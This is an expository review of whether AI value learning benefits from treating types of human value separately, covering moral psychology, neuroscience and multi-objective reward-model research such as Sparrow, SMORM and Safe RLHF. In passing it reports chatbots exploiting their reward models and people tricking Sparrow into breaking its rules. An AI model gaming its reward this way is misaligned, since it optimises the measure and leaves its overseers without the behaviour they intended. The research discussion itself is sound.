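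This is good evidence that duties can go into a utility function, but it doesn't show that types are useless. The dilemma sets lives against lives, and people accept such tragic trade-offs much more readily than taboo ones. Guzmán and colleagues also suggest that the considerations that go into the utility function come from separate mental systems for family, trade and cooperation in groups, each with its own rules. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who attributes moral judgement to a contest between emotion and reasoning, has replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that it can't explain compromises as consistent as these.

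The objection also concerns what a machine can represent, but Miller's case is stronger as a claim about what a machine can predict. Someone has to put the −20 into the student's utility function. A machine that did not sort values into types would need to see how the student reacts to an offer of money for Jerusalem, then learn separately how the student reacts to an offer of money for the right of return. A machine that recognised both values as sacred could predict the second reaction from the first. Miller's critic accepted this point and agreed that an AI would learn values faster and better by understanding different values in different ways. Miller agreed that labelling a value a "religious taboo" would be pointless unless the label affected how the machine learned, generalised or decided.

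### Learning a rule from one example

Research on how people learn moral rules gives some idea of how much a type could help. Suppose a child sees someone told off for treading mud into the carpet. The rule might forbid making the carpet dirty, or it might also forbid letting it get dirty, for instance by failing to stop the dog. Say that 10 kinds of incident break the narrow rule and 20 break the broad one. If each kind is equally likely to come up as an example, the chance of n examples that all break the narrow rule is

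P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds the rule covers)ⁿ

One example favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and five favour it by 32 to 1. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues call this the size principle in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, and argue that it can explain distinctions that others attribute to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. *Learning social rules (2016)*, a blog post on their work, describes experiments in which people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other harmful acts, but not to failures to prevent harm.

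The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because people reached this conclusion from a single example, when the odds should still have been low. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people also learn what rules are generally like, forming what Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis. If you open several bags of marbles and find that each contains only one colour, you can infer the colour of the whole next bag from a single marble. Similarly, if nine in ten of the rules a child knows forbid only acts, the odds that the carpet rule does too start at 9 to 1. One example raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. As this account predicts, people who had just learned three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome expected the next rule to do the same.

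An overhypothesis is close to what Miller wants from a value type, since it lets a learner extend a new rule correctly from very little evidence. The idea also suggests that learners can find the types for themselves. However, the experiments covered only kinds of rule, not the difference between a rule and a taste. Defenders of an innate moral grammar also object that the rules children master are far more complicated, with exceptions for things like self-defence and honest mistakes.

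People also make assumptions about actions the rules don't mention. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), those who had learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and those who had learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. They were less likely to assume an action was allowed if it might do harm. Tastes don't seem to work this way. If the mother tells her assistant not to let the baby near the stairs or the oven, it can infer that the garden pond is probably off limits too, because the baby could be harmed there. But it can't infer from her fondness for croissants whether she permits toast.

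However, people may not always treat a given problem as the same type. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes experiments in which people faced 13 dilemmas and saw how their decisions turned out. At first, about half followed the moral rule and half weighed costs and benefits. Many then shifted towards whichever approach had led to better outcomes. They learned more easily when the better approach was weighing costs and benefits, and the researchers suggest this is because it is a single strategy, whereas each dilemma involved different rules.

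### Several valuation systems in one brain

Neuroscientists have found at least three ways the brain assigns value to actions. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes a model-based (or goal-directed) system, which works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. A model-free (or habitual) system relies on how well an action has turned out before. A Pavlovian system produces reflexes, such as drawing back from something threatening.

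The difference matters when circumstances change. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a standard test in which researchers train an animal to work for a food, then make the food unpleasant. The animal stops working for the food if its training was brief, but carries on if the training was long. A machine that watched the mother buy a croissant every morning could make a similar mistake and keep ordering them long after she had stopped liking them.

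Crockett uses the three systems to explain moral judgements about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a large man falls in front of it. People are much less willing to push him off a bridge than to drop him through a trapdoor with a switch, although he dies either way. In Crockett's account, each system assigns a value to the action, and the brain adds up the values and turns the total into a probability of acting. Suppose the model-based system gives +2 to saving the five in both cases. If the other systems together give −1 to flipping the switch and −3 to pushing the man, the totals are +1 and −1. Under the Boltzmann formula, people would then approve of the switch 73% of the time and the push 27% of the time.

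This supports the idea that people value things in more than one way, but the systems don't correspond to Miller's types. Crockett argues that moral rules probably arise from interactions between all three systems. Everyday activities can involve all three too. *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* describes a student whose Pavlovian system values English as a subject. The student's habitual system values revising vocabulary each morning, and the goal-directed system selects which subject to concentrate on over the holidays. The mother may likewise go to Mass partly from habit and partly because she thinks it is good for her child.

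There is also evidence that the brain compares different goods on a common scale. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that activity in one region tracked how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that some such studies used only rewards, so the activity might reflect how much an item grabs attention rather than how much the person values it. A common scale for things people happily buy, such as trinkets and snacks, also may not extend to sacred values, since Berns and colleagues found more activity in parts of the parietal cortex for values that people would sell than for those they refused to sell.

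### Who should find the types

Miller's critic also thought that Miller had too much faith in programmers, who would get much wrong if they tried to write down by hand how each type of value works. Miller replied that he had never proposed this. He didn't know how to build value types into a machine, and was arguing only that someone needs to work out how. That is a fair reply, but it offers no method, and engineers have only begun to test whether giving each type its own learning mechanism helps.

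Miller had already made the best argument against his own view. If values affect what people do and say, the types should show up as patterns in the data, and a powerful enough algorithm that learned from every book, film, purchase, vote and sermon ever recorded could find them. It might even describe them better than psychologists do, since psychologists have worked from tiny samples and through their own cultural biases. Miller suspects that this is possible in principle. Language models have since trained on a large share of what people have written, including work on the psychology of taboos, so part of his thought experiment has come true.

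He still worries about how anyone would know whether the machine had got the types right. Its categories might make no sense to us, and it might not act on even a correct model of our values. The critic answered that hand-built categories would be just as hard to check, which seems correct. More practically, Miller suggests testing a system on every type of value that matters, because one that handles food and films well could still go wrong over religion or sex. Such tests don't require anyone to understand the machine's categories. For example, researchers could have it predict how people will react to a payment in a dispute over something sacred, then survey the people involved. They would need to choose a dispute that nobody has studied, since a language model's training data may well cover the one over Jerusalem.

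## Whether separate learning mechanisms work better

Miller wanted machines to handle different types of value differently, but proposed no method for doing so. Engineers have built many systems with separate parts for separate goals, mostly for practical reasons, such as preventing a chatbot from becoming less safe as it becomes more helpful. Their experiments are the closest thing to a test of Miller's idea, although few involve anything Miller would call a type of value.

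The parts can be separate in several ways. Suppose a household assistant has to learn what Miller's working mother thinks about food and about her baby's safety.

| What is separate | How the assistant would learn |
|---|---|
| Labels | One network scores everything, and each example comes with a label saying "food" or "safety" |
| Output heads | One network processes the situation, and two small final layers turn the result into a food score and a safety score |
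| Models | Two networks learn the two scores and share nothing |
| Kinds of rule | The assistant looks for the best food score among the options that stay within a safety limit |

An assistant with an unconnected model for each of the two values can still add up the models' scores, and so accept a less safe cot in exchange for enough good pastries. It treats the values differently only if it follows a different kind of rule.

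### When separation saves data

Suppose Ann judges routes to work by speed, comfort and safety, and each has ten levels. If her values for the three add up, a machine has to learn 10 numbers for each, or 30 in all. If they interact freely, any combination of levels could have any value, so the machine has to learn 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. (The exact figures are 27 and 999, because comparisons identify only differences in value.) At 20 judgements per number, the machine needs 600 judgements if her values add up and 20,000 if they interact freely. If they interact in pairs but not all three at once, three tables of 100 numbers, one for each pair, are enough.

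The saving comes from assuming that the values add up, not from having three learners. A single network that could only add would need the same 30 numbers, while three networks feeding a fourth that could combine their outputs in any way would need 1,000 again. If the assumption is false, the machine reaches a wrong answer sooner. It would be false if, for example, Ann liked smooth road surfaces in general but didn't care about them on roads where lorries pass within inches of her.

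Separation can also reduce the data needed to learn the values of many people. Suppose 1,000 commuters agree about what makes a route comfortable or safe, but differ in how much weight they give to each. A machine could learn the 30 shared numbers once and then three weights per person, for a total of 3,030 numbers. Learning all 30 numbers separately for each person would mean learning 30,000.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, makes a bolder claim, that machines can learn human values only if those values depend on a small number of underlying dimensions. It relies on a bound that Abbeel and Ng proved for apprenticeship learning, under which the following number of demonstrations is enough:

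m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features in the reward, γ is the discount factor, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of failure. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, 1,000 features require about 21 billion demonstrations and 10 features require about 120 million, roughly 180 times fewer.

The bound gives a sufficient number, and far fewer might be enough, so it doesn't support the post's conclusion that complex values would be hopeless to learn. One commenter objected to treating a small number of dimensions as a sign of simplicity. A language model may represent goodness along a single direction, but it probably represents elephants that way too, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network already contains the concept.

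### Labels compared with heads

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early example of a system trained on separate labels. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats, and asked raters about one rule at a time. A single network, given a rule and a reply, then learned to predict whether the reply broke the rule. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, much less often than with a model that had only been prompted to behave well. That model lacked all of Sparrow's extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate rules contributed. Some of the rules resemble human prohibitions, while others make sense only for a chatbot.

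Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, made a more direct comparison. They used a well-known dataset of paired chatbot replies in which some raters judged helpfulness, mostly on ordinary requests, and others judged harmlessness, mostly on attempts to get a harmful reply. A reward model trained on this data never learns which reply to an ordinary request is more harmless, or which reply to a harmful request is more helpful. The researchers used a version of the data with artificial labels for these missing cases, so they could vary how often the type of request matched the quality being judged.

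One model received the rater's aim as an extra input, and another had a separate head for each aim on a shared network. A third added an opposing network like CausalRM's to the two-headed design, to make the rater's aim harder to predict from the shared representation.

When request and aim always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. All three models improved once the training data included some mismatched cases. The two-headed model did significantly better than the one with labels, and the opposing network helped further, especially when mismatched cases were rare.

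Both models learned from the same data, so this is good evidence that separate heads can make a reward model more robust than labels can. The comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency. Helpfulness and harmlessness are closer to human values than most qualities that engineers separate, but both heads learned in the same way. No arrangement of heads made up for cases that were missing from the data.

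Another of their experiments suggests that this problem is common. They scored replies by a formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three-quarters to following instructions, then trained ordinary reward models on the resulting choices. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, a model was right 64.5% of the time on test cases where they favoured different replies. When their correlation in training was 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. Accuracy on familiar cases fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so ordinary testing would have missed most of the decline. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. Collecting more replies that are truthful but ignore the instructions, and more that follow the instructions but are untruthful, might therefore help more than adding another head.

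### Separate models compared with a shared network

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang and colleagues compared using separate models to using heads on a shared network. They studied ordinary reward models, which give one overall score, and models that learn several scores from ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A model with several scores is harder to exploit in principle, because a reply has to do well on every attribute. But detailed ratings are expensive, so these models tend to have less data and make more mistakes.

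Their method, SMORM, trains both kinds of head on one network f by minimising the sum of two losses:

loss = −log σ(w · f(chosen) − w · f(rejected)) + ‖W f(rated) − ratings‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the overall head, w. The second is the squared error of the attribute heads, W. If the overall head scores the chosen reply 1 point above the rejected one, its loss is 0.31. If the attribute heads predict 3 for a reply's correctness when the rater gave it 4, and get everything else right, they add a loss of 1. Both losses change f, so each head affects the representation the other uses. The comparisons and the ratings don't have to involve the same replies.

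The researchers tested this out of distribution by training reward models on one collection of questions and then using them to improve a small chatbot's answers to another. They tried reinforcement learning, and they also tried sampling up to 405 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They then used a larger reward model, trained on the second collection, to check whether the answers had really improved.

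Training one model to give an overall score and another to score individual attributes, then averaging their scores, worked better than two existing methods for preventing a chatbot from exploiting its reward model. One of those methods, ODIN, has separate heads for quality and length, and the chatbot trained with it got worse in the reinforcement learning test. But when the task was to pick the best of many answers, the averaged scores did worse than the overall model alone, because the attribute model was weak and its mistakes affected the average. SMORM beat all of these methods in both tests.

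Joint training also made each head more accurate. The table shows how often the heads preferred the better reply on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Network and number of comparisons | Overall head alone | Overall head in SMORM | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads in SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
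| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

With both networks, training with SMORM on 40,000 comparisons gave a better overall head than training without it on 400,000. SMORM also used 20,000 rated replies, which cost more to collect, so the saving was less than tenfold. A fairer test turned the ratings into comparisons, so that joint training had no new information. The attribute heads still improved by 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on another.

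These results support a shared network more than separate learning mechanisms. After joint training, the overall head worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads, so most of the benefit came from training the shared network on the attributes. A system could learn about several values separately and then act on one score.

The theory behind SMORM also relies on an assumption that suits quality attributes better than values. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high overall score guarantees a fairly high average attribute score, provided that the two tend to rise together. Correct and coherent replies are usually better, but a value that often conflicts with what raters prefer, such as telling people things they don't want to hear, may break this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a reply with a fairly high average can still score very badly on one attribute.

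### Heads that nobody chose

SMORM needs someone to decide on the attributes and pay people to rate them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to find the heads in ordinary comparisons instead. A reward model computes a list of numbers for each reply, and for each of 550,000 comparisons they subtracted the rejected reply's list from the chosen reply's. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They used the first 100 directions as heads.

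The method fits a new user by weighting the heads according to how well each predicts a few of that user's choices. The weight on head i is

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the head's average loss on those choices. With only two heads and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the weights would be 73% and 27%.

Luo and colleagues tested this on five qualities, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness, with five example choices for each.

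| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Several trained heads on a shared network | 72.1% | 83.2% |
| Random heads (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random heads (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Heads from principal component analysis | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With only five examples per user, this is some of the better evidence that a decomposed reward model can reduce the data needed for a new user. The gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the benefit, though, because the single head couldn't adapt to the five examples. Random heads that did adapt came within about 5 or 6 points of the decomposed model, so having many different heads to choose from evidently matters a lot, whether or not they correspond to anything. With only three examples, the results were unstable and using fewer heads sometimes worked better.

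The "users" were also just qualities of writing. On a separate test with 15 examples per category, the method did best overall, but not on safety, the category closest to a moral value. Its safety scores were 78.3% with Gemma and 88.5% with Llama, both slightly below those of the better set of random heads.

Miller suspected that a powerful enough algorithm could find the types of human value in the data. The heads this method finds don't correspond to such types. In the Gemma model, one head was best at both humour and user-friendliness, and another was best at both storytelling and creative language. The mathematics also forces the heads to be at right angles to each other, but human values need not be.

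### Shared meanings and personal weights

The calculation about 1,000 commuters assumed that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built on this assumption. The method learns what each value means (its "grounding") from comparisons made with only that value in mind, then learns how a person weights the values (their "value system") from their behaviour.

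In their example, a driver chooses between a short trip through a congested city centre and a longer one on the highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0, or −5.6, and the highway at −5.4. She takes the highway, although she cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. A machine that assumed she cares most about the value on which her chosen route scores better would wrongly conclude that she puts sustainability first.

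Learning the groundings requires knowing how much better one route is than another, not just which is better. Experts therefore give a graded answer between 0 and 1. For these two routes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the city route 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network for each value then learns to reproduce the grades. To learn the weights, the machine tries different weights until a simulated driver with them would use each road as often as the real driver does.

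The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism against saving lives at any cost. The learned groundings ranked pairs of action sequences correctly at least 98% of the time, and the method recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to these two values to within about 0.002.

The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the groundings almost perfectly, but some of the weights less accurately. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on faster roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of this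 driver's preferences between routes, but they could be much less accurate in a city where driving on faster roads uses more fuel. Learning the groundings separately did not resolve this ambiguity, because it came from the driver's behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen routes are enough to learn its grounding. Their experiments used 7,000 comparisons per value in Shanghai and 10,000 in the fire. They didn't test smaller amounts or a rival method, so the experiments provide little evidence about sample efficiency. The simulated people also made their choices by adding up weighted values, as the method assumes. Real people may not choose this way. For example, the researchers suggest that a driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in crowded areas.

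A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, groups people with similar weights and does compare its method with an existing algorithm. In a version of the firefighter simulation, the new method matched individuals' preferences 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the existing algorithm. In a driving simulation with three values, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. But every method in the comparison used one network per value, so the results don't show whether using separate networks helped.

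In both papers, each part is a named human value, but these values aren't value types in Miller's sense, because every network learns its value in the same way and the machine adds up the results.

### Limits and quantities

Miller's mother might buy a cheaper pastry but never a less safe cot. A system can represent this by maximising one score and keeping another within a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then looked for the chatbot π that would

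maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

During training, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it once the cost falls below d, so nobody has to decide in advance how much weight to give harm relative to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues found that this balanced the two better than fixed weights did. Their comparison wasn't mainly about unfamiliar situations or the amount of data.

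The limit applies to the average cost across replies, so it works very differently from a taboo. Hardly anyone would excuse a betrayal because the person had been kind ten times, but if d is 0, the limit allows a reply with a cost of 5 if ten others each have a cost of −1.

Other researchers learn limits from behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as inferring the unstated constraints that experts follow from demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the machine this reward:

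r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + log ζ(s, a)

Here ζ is 1 for a clearly allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is minus infinity, an allowed action keeps its normal reward, and no reward can make up for a forbidden action. The paper tests robustness by checking whether the limits still work for agents with different bodies or goals.

The best reason to learn a constraint separately is probably that it can be reused. Suppose a robot watches someone carry full cups to a table without tilting them. If it learns a single reward for the whole task, it has to start again when the cups need to go on a shelf. Five destinations and five ways of handling objects make 25 whole tasks to learn, but only 10 parts if each is learned separately. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits demonstrations into a reward for the task and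 a remaining constraint that doesn't depend on the task. It tested in simulation whether the constraints carried over to new objects. The constraints in this research are mostly physical, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism suits human prohibitions.

Behaviour often can't show whether someone treats something as an absolute limit or just strongly dislikes it. If a mother has only ever turned down small discounts on unsafe cots, her choices fit both. A mistake in either direction matters, but a false limit is harder to correct by weighing other evidence. A false limit against any risk to her baby would, for instance, rule out driving the baby to Mass.

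### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*, took separation further. They simulated agents that had to keep several bodily needs satisfied, a little like an animal looking for food and water. Some agents had a separate learner for each need and chose actions by combining the learners' estimates. Others had a single learner for all the needs.

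The agents with separate learners coped better when the environment changed and when the researchers added more needs. Dulberg and colleagues think this is partly because a neglected need draws the agent towards places it would otherwise not visit, so it explores without special instructions. The experiment tests robustness against a sensible baseline. But all the learners worked in the same way, and the agents knew their own needs from the start, whereas a value-learning machine has to find out what somebody else wants.

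Whether separate learners help should depend on how much the goals conflict. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, measure conflict with a coefficient Γ, which is 0 if the same behaviour suits every goal and K − 1 if K goals lead an agent into entirely different situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's total shortfall over T attempts grows in proportion to √((1 + Γ)T), ignoring some other factors. With four goals that lead to entirely different situations, Γ is 3 and the total shortfall is twice what it would be without conflict. The agent would need four times as many attempts to reach the same average shortfall as it would without conflict.

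Their algorithm keeps a small set of policies, sends each attempt to whichever policy scores best under the current weights, and trains only that policy on the result. On a set of robot tasks, it did 4.3% better than the strongest alternative. Goals that call for similar behaviour can share a policy and its data, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate policy for each goal. As in the study of bodily needs, the rewards were known, so the experiment tested how well the algorithm acts on values rather than whether it can learn them.

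### Values that do not add up

Most of these methods assume that values can be added together, and some human values can. The formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to choices about war has one term for civilians and one for soldiers, so a machine could learn the two terms separately. Values in taboo trade-offs don't combine this way. To the student in the dispute over Jerusalem, money was good in itself but made losing the city worse. Adding a score for money to a score for the city cannot produce that result. Simple separation therefore works worst for the values where Miller's argument seems strongest.

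Value types could still speed up learning, as Miller's critic accepted. Suppose ten things are sacred to someone, and offering any of ten ordinary goods in exchange for any of them would be an insult. A machine that learned about each insult individually would have to learn 100 facts. If it understood the general pattern, it would need only 21, namely whether each of the 20 things is sacred and how bad such an offer is. This assumes that every such offer is equally bad, which is surely too simple, but even a rough version would greatly reduce what the machine has to learn. None of the experiments above tests this, because none uses different learning mechanisms for tastes, taboos and duties.

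Dividing values in the wrong place could also lose information. Suppose the mother's assistant has one learner for food and another for religion. The first could learn that she likes steak and the second that she goes to Mass, but neither would easily learn that she avoids meat on Fridays in Lent. A shared network could learn that connection. However, heads built on a shared language model may inherit any confusion in it, such as between moral goodness and good grammar.

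Finally, a system with separate parts has to combine them, for example in a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the weights are meaningless without the units. If a machine measures Ann's journeys in hours instead of minutes, it has to multiply the weight on time by 60 to make the same choices. A sum also allows large gains on one value to hide losses on another. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a chatbot trained on the plain average of three scores with one that has a separate output head for each score.

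| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Separate heads | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The average produced the most helpful chatbot, but it was less honest and less truthful than before training. The separate heads improved all three scores. Part of the difference may come from the training algorithm, because the first chatbot was trained with reinforcement learning and the second with direct preference optimisation. Two other methods based on direct preference optimisation also improved all three scores, and the better of them reached 0.62, 0.35 and 0.23. Compared with that method, which is a fairer baseline, the separate heads scored only about 0.02 higher on each measure.
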